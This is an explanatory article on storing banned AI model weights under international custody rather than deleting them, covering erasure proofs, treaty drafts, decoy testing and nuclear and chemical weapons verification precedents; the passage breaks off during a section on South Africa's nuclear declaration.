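# International custody of AI model weights as an alternative to deleting them

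## What custody of model weights means and where the idea stands

International custody of AI model weights is a proposed way of dealing with AI models that already exist when states agree to ban them. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and developers store them as ordinary computer files. The state or company that owns a banned model would hand those files to an international body, which would keep them encrypted, in sealed hardware, under inspection. Deleting the files is the obvious alternative, but a state that shows inspectors it has wiped a disk cannot show them that no other copy exists.

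The closest working precedent is the inspection of nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measure and seal the material so that other governments don't have to take a state's word that none of it has gone into weapons. Weights would be much harder to inspect than uranium because they are data that can be copied, so sealing one copy wouldn't show that no others exist.

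### Weights, copies and file sizes

A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a set of numbers called weights. The program specifies which multiplications and additions the computer carries out, and in what order. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, thousands of specialised chips start with random weights, make predictions about a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The developer then saves the weights. To use the model, an operator loads them onto chips and enters a question, a step known as inference.

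Nearly all the expense of making an AI model goes into finding its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Whoever has the weights file, the program that runs it and enough chips can run the model without the developer's data, staff or permission. A bit-for-bit copy behaves in the same way as the original and has the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. No test can show which of the two came first. Nuclear accounting relies on the fact that uranium moved to a new store is missing from the old one, but a file that arrives somewhere new is usually still in the old place as well.

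Weight files are small enough to fit on a portable drive. A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes about eleven minutes over a link of 25 gigabits per second, a speed that Scher and colleagues use in defining when separate machines count as one cluster. Scher and colleagues expect satellites and power records to reveal data centres with more than 10,000 top-end AI chips, but these methods would not reveal a drive stored in a drawer.

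Negotiators would have to specify which files a treaty means by "the model", because one model exists in many forms. During training, the developer regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A checkpoint from the last days of training can be nearly as capable as the finished model. It is often larger because the training software also saves the values it needs to resume training. In one common set-up, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model.

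Compressed versions are smaller. Engineers round each weight to one byte or half a byte, which shrinks the file to 1 terabyte or 500 gigabytes, often with a modest loss of quality. Developers also train finished models further for a particular customer or task. The resulting fine-tuned variant may be a complete new set of weights, or a small add-on file that holds only the changes and needs the base model to work. A complete variant has a different hash from its base model even when the two behave almost alike, so checking files against a list of known hashes will not identify it. There are also exact duplicates: backups, the spare copies that storage systems make in case a disk fails, and a working copy in every data centre the company uses to serve customers. Some of those data centres belong to other firms.

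Some weights can no longer be recalled because their developers have published them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that, as of mid-2025, exceeded their proposed limit on training computation. They expected many of these to have open weights by the time an agreement took effect, and concluded that preventing people from using them was not feasible. Custody is therefore an option only for weights that their owners have kept private.

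### Deletion and sealed custody

A ban requires deleting every usable copy of the weights, in all these forms, wherever they are. Erasing the copies a state has declared is easier than showing that no undeclared copies remain. Proofs of erasure cannot show this, because they cover only the device being tested.

Sealed custody means storing encrypted weights in closed, inspected hardware that no party can open and use alone. Handing over a file leaves the original in place, so the depositor (the state or company that hands over the weights) must still delete every copy except the one in custody. A hidden copy, meaning a usable one that the depositor neither declared nor handed over, defeats custody just as it defeats deletion.

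Depositing a model's weights preserves one copy, which the parties can recover if they jointly decide to, whereas the only way back after a complete deletion is to train again at full cost. This matters because the proposed bans are meant to end at some point. Scher and colleagues want theirs to last, possibly for decades, until researchers can build more capable systems safely. An owner who expects a ban to end has less reason to hide a copy if the treaty preserves one. However, the store itself becomes a target. A state that seized the weights and the means to decrypt them would skip the months of training that might otherwise give other states time to react.

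Under a custody arrangement, the depositor would declare the model and every form in which it is stored. Inspectors would test whether the files are what the depositor claims and record their hashes. The parties would then encrypt the weights into ciphertext, which is useless without the key, and divide the key into shares so that a set number of shareholders, say three of five, must act together to decrypt it. The research organisation Forethought has proposed key-sharing of this general kind. The custodian, the international body responsible for the store, would lock the ciphertext in sealed hardware on the territory of a host state, and the depositor would erase its remaining copies while inspectors watch. Inspectors would return to check the seals and the ciphertext, aiming to maintain what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has changed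 or removed the item since they last verified it. The store would open only when enough shareholders agree, and the treaty would have to settle in advance what the other parties do if the host state breaks the seals.

### What the treaty drafts provide

So far, there are only partial proposals for custody of model weights. The relevant treaty drafts deal mainly with chips, and a custody clause would have to borrow from rules written for other purposes.

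The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that wants states to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They are a November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both have fifteen articles and the same structure. Both ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency.

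The clause closest to custody is in Article IV, which requires a state to give the agency, on request, checkpoints from a reported run, including the final trained model. This lets the agency monitor the model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Such access falls well short of custody because the owner keeps its own copy and continues to use it. The clause also covers the wrong models for a ban, since it applies to runs that states report in advance, which are mostly permitted ones. The agency could request the weights of a large older model only if the owner trained it further using more than 10²² FLOP, the threshold for a reportable run. Both drafts allow such further training up to 10²³ FLOP.

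Article V bars states from destroying AI chips without oversight. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the agency is satisfied that they are gone. A certificate records the destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. States must also keep a register of their larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where these exist, update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. The rule that an item counts as existing until somebody certifies otherwise would suit weights well. The certificate itself would be less suitable, because destroying a chip leaves one fewer in the world, whereas a certificate that a file of weights was erased does not show that no other copies exist.

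Article VII comes closer to custody. If the agency cannot get sufficient assurance that chips are free of prohibited work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices continually verify that they stay off. The chips are preserved but cannot be used. Outside control would not require a change of ownership. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep title to the chips in monitored facilities, and a depositor could likewise still own weights that it can no longer use alone.

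Neither draft requires anyone to destroy existing weights. The closest wording concerns "ASI-enabling assets", a term that neither draft defines. Under Article XII, states that have taken action, which may include military force, against a violator must stop once they have verified that the violator has surrendered or destroyed its chip clusters or such assets. Under Article XV, a state that leaves the agreement must move its clusters and these assets out of its territory into approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. The only example given of such assets is equipment for manufacturing chips. If negotiators defined the term to include weights, Article XV would give a departing state the choice between custody abroad and destruction. Scher and colleagues mention a related option that they left out of their text, placing key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate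 or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

The drafters left existing weights alone partly because software is harder to control than chips, which pass through a handful of factories. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes software as "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". Scher and colleagues also wanted people to keep the AI services they already had. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They acknowledge that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, states would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as the training of new models.

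In that case, someone with a hidden copy could run it on hardware that the chip rules leave unmonitored. Both drafts exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s, an AI chip designed by the American company NVIDIA, from monitoring. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is a poor tool for training a forbidden model, but running a finished one takes far less computation. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen have 1.28 terabytes, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight.

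For a future custodian, the two MIRI drafts differ most in who directs the agency and what it must disclose. If Anyone Builds It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen states, which takes most decisions by majority. The agency keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that does the agency's work. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, a ban that If Anyone Builds It lacks. But the technical body must pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to both governments, so a custodian under the same duty could hardly keep one side's weights from the other. Article XIII conflicts with this because it denies states access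 to models they did not train unless the owner consents. A custody clause would have to specify which rule prevails.

An older proposal is stricter about existing models. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a text under which states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban on possession would make it unlawful to keep the weights of an existing model above the limit, which in practice implies deletion. But the draft does not explicitly require their destruction, set a deadline for it, or provide for custody. Read literally, it rules out custody, because an owner could not transfer the weights to a custodian and the host state would have to prohibit the custodian from holding them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties Miotti drew on, combines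 its ban with a duty to destroy existing stocks and an organisation that monitors their destruction.

A treaty built on Miotti's text would therefore need an explicit exception for the custodian. A custodian might also be useful under such a treaty, because the draft foresees an international agency that studies highly powerful AI systems. States could lift the limit if that agency obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely.

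### The diplomatic position

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue. He said he expected it to cover the testing of models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

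Weights may come up late in any such process. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from first contacts to a full agreement. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but would expressly exclude its weights.

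## What can be verified when weights are deleted

A state that reports deleting a banned model may mean that one device, such as a storage drive, no longer holds the weights, that none of its declared devices holds them, or that no usable copy exists anywhere. Inspectors can check a single device well, and with a reliable inventory they can repeat the check on every declared device. But a ban works only if no usable copy exists anywhere, and nobody knows how to verify that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

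### Erasing one device

An inspector cannot rely on a drive's list of its contents to confirm that weights were deleted, because an owner who controls the software that produces the list can make a full drive look empty. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they tried to clear malicious software from cheap networked devices such as sensors, because that software could fake the device's reply. They devised a procedure called a proof of secure erasure, in which the inspector's computer, known as the verifier, sends the device so much new data that storing it leaves no room for anything old.

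Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published the earliest version in 2010, and Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, summarise how it works. Applied to a drive of 2 terabytes, the steps would be:

1. The verifier establishes how much the drive can store.
2. It generates 2 terabytes of fresh random data and sends them to the drive, which must overwrite everything it holds to make room.
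3. The device takes the last few bytes to arrive as a key and uses them to compute a keyed hash, which depends on the key as well as on the data.
4. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy of the data and compares the two.

The device cannot begin the calculation without the key, which arrives last. It therefore has to store all the earlier data and cannot process and discard each piece as it arrives.

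The data must be random because a device could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved to keep old files. With random data, a counting argument rules this out. Suppose a device with *n* bits of memory reserves *y* bits for old data. The remaining memory can be in at most 2ⁿ⁻ʸ different states, but the verifier picked one of 2ⁿ equally likely strings, so the device's chance of reproducing the whole string is at most 2⁻ʸ. If it reserves just 10 bytes, or 80 bits, the chance is below one in 10²⁴. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument in a formal proof for a related protocol. Perito and Tsudik argued for the security of their own version only informally.

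A correct answer means that at one moment the device held almost nothing but the verifier's data. The small program that runs the procedure has to stay in memory because it cannot overwrite itself.

All this assumes that the verifier knows the true size of the memory. Under the definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019), erasure counts only if the data fill all of the device's writable memory. But many storage drives contain more memory than they show the user, which lets them replace worn-out cells. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on wiping storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The July 2025 draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900. Five such drives have 620 gigabytes out of the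 user's reach, enough for a trillion-parameter model in its 500-gigabyte compressed form. An owner able to rewrite the drives' internal software might hide the model there while every drive passed a test sized for 900 gigabytes.

Proofs of secure erasure also have a more modest purpose than permanent data destruction, which has to withstand a forensic laboratory. Both Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues draw this distinction. The proofs can be enough for malicious software, which does no harm once the device can no longer run it, but a government that wanted its weights back could afford the laboratory. According to NIST, overwriting typically hinders recovery even with advanced laboratory techniques, but it may miss the spare cells in flash memory. Some drives have a built-in command that reaches every cell, but anyone relying on it has to trust that the manufacturer implemented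 it properly.

For a treaty, destroying the drives while inspectors watch would be simpler than relying on a proof of secure erasure. NIST lists melting, incineration and dissolving in acid among its methods. It advises against shredding and pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because drives now store data so densely that fragments may remain readable. Drives are cheap compared with the cost of training a large model. A computer's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A proof of secure erasure would be most useful where the owner wants to keep the hardware.

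### Ruling out outside help

The basic procedure fails if the device passes the random data to a second machine, which stores the data and computes the fingerprint while the weights stay on the device. Early designs therefore required the device to be isolated, so that it could communicate only with the verifier. Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming the radio signals of all other devices nearby. Trujillo-Rasua objected that an attacker can get around jamming, which may also be illegal on some wireless bands.

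He proposed timing the device's answers instead. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer cannot have come from far away. He proved that a secure protocol exists if the accomplice is at least some minimum distance from the verifier, however small, and that none exists if the distance is zero. He did not show how likely a cheating device was to pass.

Bursuc and colleagues supplied that number for three new protocols. In the simplest, the verifier again fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time and rejects any wrong or late answer. The accomplice may help before and between the questions, but is too far away to help answer one in time. A device that has kept a fraction *f* of the blocks answers one question correctly with probability *f*, and *r* questions in a row with probability about *f* to the power *r*.

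In one worked example, a device with 100 kilobytes of memory keeps 6 kilobytes of malicious software, which leaves room for only 94 per cent of the blocks it is supposed to store. Its chance of answering all 112 questions is 0.94¹¹², just under one in a thousand.

In the other two protocols, the verifier doesn't have to send enough data to fill the memory. It sends a short random seed, and the device computes the blocks from it with a hash function. Each block depends on several earlier ones, arranged so that a device that has discarded some blocks needs a long calculation to restore them and misses the deadline. The third protocol gives up some security for speed.

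Gil-Pons and colleagues then tested seven protocols, including these three, on three small Texas Instruments microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away acting as verifier over Bluetooth. With the fastest suitable hash function for each device, a complete run took between 1.3 and 31.1 seconds. The quickest run used an older protocol that guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The 2024 protocols took at least 6.8 seconds. No protocol was best in every setting, and connection speed mattered more than the theory had suggested.

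The experiments erased far less data than a set of model weights contains. Gil-Pons and colleagues erased 2 kilobytes on two of the devices and at most 8 on the third, in a block of memory set aside for the test. A 2-terabyte file is about 250 million times larger than 8 kilobytes. The team ran the 2024 protocols with 71 timed questions. If the verifier accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a cheat, this guarantees that a device has erased 90 per cent of its memory. The other 10 per cent of a 2-terabyte drive is 200 gigabytes, so three drives could together hide the compressed model.

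More questions would narrow the gap. Gil-Pons and colleagues estimated that reaching 99 per cent would take hundreds of questions, which they considered inefficient for their devices. By the simple formula above, limiting the doubtful part of a 2-terabyte drive to 1 gigabyte would take about 13,800 questions. A wired connection could probably handle them in seconds.

Timing works less well for large drives than for small devices. A solid-state drive typically takes about 100 microseconds to fetch a block, and the verifier has to allow for that delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 20 kilometres in the same time, so an accomplice with faster memory could be almost 10 kilometres away and still answer in time. Treaty inspectors can enter the building, so it would be easier for them to disconnect the drives from the network and test them in a shielded room. Isolation is impractical for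 thousands of scattered sensors but much more feasible for racks of drives in one place.

### From one device to every copy

Even a perfect test shows only what one memory contained at one moment. The owner could have copied the weights to another drive the day before and could copy them back the day after. The verifier would send the same data and receive the same answer whether the owner had deleted the model or moved it.

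To show that every declared device is clean, inspectors need a list of the devices, a way to recognise each one, such as a serial number, and a successful test of each. They also have to prevent the owner from moving weights from untested drives to drives that have already passed, either by testing all the drives at once or by sealing each one after its test. Testing a thousand 2-terabyte drives one after another, by filling each over a link of 25 gigabits per second, would take more than a week. Inspectors could use the chip register in the MIRI drafts to find the larger data centres, but it doesn't list the drives on which weights are stored. The treaty would need a separate inventory of storage, and inspectors would still have to judge whether that inventory was complete.

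The claim that no copy exists anywhere is even harder to verify, because it covers undeclared devices. A single copy would disprove it, and no number of empty drives can rule one out. Barnett, of MIRI, argues that a state that had deleted a model might still be unable to convince others that it had. Ordinary training produces checkpoints and also spreads many instances of the model across different hardware.

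Barnett thinks a tamper-proof log of the training run would not show that no copy of the weights survives either. Someone might extract the weights through a side channel, inferring them from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. This would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer has the hardware in its own building. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, other states should at least monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for weights leaving. Even this might fail, because a copy could have left before the monitoring began.

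Barnett uses the argument to support MIRI's position that states should prevent the training of such models. The point about copies follows from how developers train models and store files, so it applies even if one rejects that position.

Inspectors could gather some indirect evidence about copies that left a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre and recording hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the operator to send the original data to a facility that checks the data without revealing them to the auditor. The operator could not substitute harmless data, because they would not match the recorded hash. The proposal also covers subtler smuggling methods, such as varying the timing of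 messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Such a system would make it much harder to secretly send a copy over the network. But it would have to be running before the developer trained the model, and someone could still carry out a copy on a drive. There is no such record of past traffic for models that already exist when a ban begins.

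### Destroying the key instead of the file

One method of deletion, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, can reach copies nobody has found. If the owner has only ever stored a file as ciphertext, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including forgotten backups and copies on other companies' servers. NIST notes that this may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because customers have no access to the physical drives. Many drives now encrypt everything they store and keep the key inside the drive, so the owner can wipe them by erasing the key.

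Destroying the encryption key does not delete the weights if anyone kept an unencrypted copy. UTHSC, a medical university in Tennessee, says in its instructions for wiping mobile devices that encryption must have been on and must have covered all the data. It also warns that nobody can verify the result of a remote wipe. A hospital can meet the encryption condition by encrypting its devices from the day it buys them. This is harder for an AI developer because the weights are unencrypted during training and, in ordinary use, the chips also need them unencrypted to run the model. Someone with access to the machines could save an unencrypted copy at either stage.

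The owner must also show that no copy of the encryption key survives. A typical modern key is 256 bits long and fits on a slip of paper. Inspectors still have to rule out a hidden copy, but the key is tens of billions of times smaller than the weights. The risk that a copy survives is greater when the key has been outside the drive. In the final version of its guidelines, released in September 2025, NIST (2025) added advice on when it may be acceptable to rely on externally managed keys.

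Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion, but only of information in quantum form. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam, 2020) describes one such scheme. The sender encodes an encrypted message in the states of quantum particles and withholds the key. The recipient can keep the particles and wait for the key, or delete the message by measuring the particles in a way that destroys the information needed to read it. The measurement results serve as a certificate that the sender can check. A recipient who produces a valid certificate can no longer read the message, even if the key later becomes public.

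Quantum certified deletion works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The owner of an ordinary file could copy it, then delete the original and still get a valid certificate. Converting existing weights into quantum form would not help, because the developer could already have copied them as ordinary data.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

Disarmament inspectors have verified the destruction of physical weapons on a very large scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required its members to declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared 72,304 tonnes. Inspectors checked the quantities against the declarations and monitored the destruction plants while they operated. On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of its declared munitions in Kentucky,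 and the OPCW confirmed that no declared stockpile remained anywhere.

Inspectors can verify the destruction of chemical weapons by measuring quantities. If a state declares 1,000 tonnes of nerve agent and inspectors see 1,000 tonnes destroyed, the declared stock is gone, and replacing it would take raw materials, a factory and time. Weights have no comparable quantity to check, because an owner who erases one of two copies can replace it from the other within minutes.

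Even with chemical weapons, inspectors could account only for what states had declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that the destruction was complete. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Destroying everything Syria had declared therefore did not prove that the declaration was complete. A secret copy of model weights would be easier to keep than a secret stock of sarin, which takes up space, leaves chemical traces and can degrade in storage.

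### Deletion orders in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already ordered companies to delete models built from data they had obtained or used unlawfully. Deleting only the data would let a company keep the benefit, since a trained model still works without its training data.

The practice began in 2019 with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Wilf-Townsend (2025) recounts in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC told the company to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms or equations, "that originated, in whole or in part, from" it. In 2021 the FTC acted against Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2024 it acted against Avast, a security software company that had sold records of its customers'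 browsing after promising to protect them from online tracking. Avast had to pay $16.5 million, and the deletion order also covered models and algorithms derived from the records.

The Everalbum order required the company to state in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models within 90 days. The FTC could also request further sworn reports and inspect records. The order did not require technical proof that any device was empty or that no copy existed elsewhere.

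Wilf-Townsend's main criticism of these orders is that they can be disproportionate to the offence. Under the FTC's wording, a company could lose a very valuable model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful. He also points out that no statute deals specifically with model deletion and that, when he wrote, no court had ruled on it. The FTC could accept a sworn statement because a company that lies risks prosecution in a country where investigators can search its offices and question its staff, and any employee who knows of a hidden copy can report it. The company also gains little from a model it dares not use in public. A government that hid a copy of a banned model, however, would control the police and prosecutors on its own territory and could use the model in secret.

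## Establishing what goes into the store

Before a custodian seals anything, inspectors must identify what the depositor has brought. The depositor would declare its files, and inspectors would hash and authenticate them. The depositor would remove its working copies only after these checks, because the running model is the best reference for checking the deposit.

### Declaring the files

A useful declaration would list files rather than models, because one model exists in many forms. Each entry would give the file's size, the device that holds it, the owner of the building and the file it derives from. Inspectors would visit the sites and compute each file's hash themselves. Exact copies share a hash, so inspectors would need to authenticate each distinct file only once, however many data centres hold it.

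A government may not want to give its rivals a list of where its most valuable files are. It could first hand over only a hash of each entry, computed with a random number mixed in so that nobody can find the address by trying likely ones. When inspectors later choose an entry, the government reveals it, and they check it against the hash and go to the site. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) applies this idea to nuclear warheads. A 2005 American report on nuclear verification had already suggested that states exchange entire stockpile declarations in hashed form and reveal them gradually. The 2025 system combines an American and a Russian hash function, so that neither side has to trust the other's. The United States and China could do the same for weights.

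Such a record prevents a state from rewriting its declaration after inspectors start asking questions, but it doesn't ensure that the declaration is true. Perry acknowledges that the system depends on accurate underlying data, and a copy that the state omitted at the start would remain missing from the record.

Hashes also identify only exact copies. Changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so the hash of a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model differs from the original's as much as an unrelated file's would. Even saving the same weights in another file format produces a new hash.

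For declared variants, inspectors can get around this by repeating the conversion. If the depositor describes a 500-gigabyte file as the compressed form of a 2-terabyte one, inspectors can run the same compression program on the larger file and see whether the hashes match. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it requires the training data and much more computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses secure audit trails, which record each change to a model as the developer makes it. An audit trail could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another, whereas a hash shows only whether the two are the same. But someone would still have to secure all the hardware and software that keeps the trail, and it would be too late to start one for a model that already exists.

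### Testing for decoys

A depositor could declare a file and let inspectors hash it, but the file could still be a decoy, such as an older model, an early checkpoint or a version that the developer has deliberately spoiled with further training. Inspectors couldn't tell a decoy from the real model by looking at the file, because both are long lists of numbers.

The incentive to submit a decoy is weaker than in nuclear disarmament. A state that wants to keep its arsenal has good reason to hand over a fake warhead, because giving up a real one leaves it with one fewer. A depositor with a hidden copy of the weights still has the model after depositing the genuine file. It would use a decoy mainly if it feared that the custodian would leak the weights to a rival, or if it wanted to conceal how capable its best model was. The other parties would then be guarding a worthless file, and would discover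 this only if they agreed to reopen the store.

In the simplest test, inspectors could run past customers' prompts through the deposited file and compare the answers with the replies those customers received from the deployed model. If a decoy gives a noticeably different answer to a fraction *p* of all prompts, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A decoy that differs on 1 per cent of prompts would pass 300 randomly chosen prompts about one time in twenty. The inspectors would have to choose the prompts from records that the depositor cannot predict, or the depositor could train a weak model to give the expected replies.

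However, genuine weights do not always reproduce an old answer word for word. Models usually choose words with some randomness, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to control this variation. Without such control, inspectors would have to accept answers that are only similar, so a compressed or lightly retrained version would probably pass too. Inspectors would also need to recreate any hidden instructions and filters in the product customers used. There would be no customer records for a model that the developer kept for internal use.

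Training records can provide stronger evidence. The developer supplies its checkpoints, data and settings, and the inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training run to see whether each leads from one checkpoint to the next. If the last stretch ends in a file with the same hash as the deposit, the deposit came from that run. This takes far less computing power than the original training. Baker and colleagues still consider it an open problem to detect data and code designed to fool this kind of check. A developer that had trained two models could also pass by depositing the weaker one with complete and truthful records and never mentioning the other.

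All these tests involve running the model, and neither side would want the other to do that alone, because the inspectors could steal the weights and the depositor could run the real model instead of the deposited file. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from whoever operates the machine. The chip loads the weights, computes hashes of the weights and the code, and signs them with a private key stored in the chip. It then runs the test and releases the results. If the signed hash of the weights matches that of the deposited file, the inspectors know which file produced the answers without seeing its weights.

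Scher and Thiergart consider this method close to solved in principle. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it needs one to four years of development, compared with one to five years for partial retraining. Their main doubt concerns the chips. When they wrote, the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, whereas a 2-terabyte model needs the memory of at least 25. NVIDIA also had not designed the mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a government with the chips in its own building would have plenty of time to attempt.

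The 2025 reports are similarly cautious. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes includes running tests, without revealing secrets, in a data centre that both sides have checked.

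These estimates may be too pessimistic for intake. The reports mainly concern large numbers of chips that their owners use every day, while a custodian would need a few dozen for a short time. The two sides could buy them together, pick some at random to take apart, and destroy the rest after the test. Until that is possible, inspectors could sit beside the developer's engineers and watch them run the tests. Scher and Thiergart regard this as workable but risky for the depositor's secrets.

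### The Trilateral Initiative

Nuclear inspectors have already worked on how to check an object they are not allowed to see. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system for monitoring plutonium and highly enriched uranium from nuclear weapons. The two governments wanted to submit weapon components for monitoring without first melting them down, but their shape and composition were secret. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others build such weapons, so the IAEA's inspectors could not have full access.

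In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the project, explains how the parties decided what to verify. They considered proving that each item was a real warhead or a specified part of one, but this would have raised far greater security concerns. They settled for confirming that a sealed container held a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and accepted that the plutonium inside might never have been part of a weapon.

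*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the equipment. It checked three properties, which the project called attributes: whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. Because the measurements from the gamma-ray detector and neutron counter would have revealed secrets, computers in a shielded cabinet compared them with the limits and displayed only a yes or a no. The computers had no hard drives, and if anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate device cut the power and erased the data. The designers called this arrangement an information barrier.

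Inspectors who see only a "yes" have to trust the equipment that displays it. The designers therefore gave the system an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified samples and see all the data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was in use, which made it harder for the host to rig it to work properly only in open mode. But the inspectors could not calibrate the equipment with real weapon components, and the unclassified samples might differ greatly from them. Two American prototypes also developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information.

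A custodian could use the same approach for weights. Inside the barrier, a computer would check whether the file contained the declared number of weights and reproduced an agreed share of recorded answers. It might also require the model to reach a minimum score on a test. The inspectors would see only whether the file had passed. Calibration should be easier than with plutonium, because inspectors could use a published model, which would resemble the secret one much more closely than an open plutonium sample resembles a secret one. But a minimum score has the same weakness as a minimum mass, because a depositor could pass with a good model while keeping a better one.

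The Trilateral Initiative ended for political rather than technical reasons. Shea quotes the joint working group's final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the inspections. In November 2001 the US and Russian governments were close to agreeing on a model legal text. But their separate plutonium agreement in 2000 had drawn attention away from the project, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and closed it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, and the system never went into operation.

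Neither government had promised to use the Trilateral system. Shea (2001) noted in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties still had no legal commitment after five years. A ban on AI models would therefore need to include a duty to deposit weights by a deadline, so that a change of government alone could not quietly end the arrangement. Even a working Trilateral system would have covered only the material each state chose to submit, and inspectors would have learned nothing about the rest.

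### Correctness and completeness in South Africa

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a state's declaration (the declared items are as described) and its completeness (nothing is left out). The IAEA had to investigate both in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and most of a seventh. The president ordered their destruction in February 1990. By September 1991, when South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA came into force, technicians had melted down the weapons' highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian nuclear authority. The government declared the uranium that October without mentioning the weapons.

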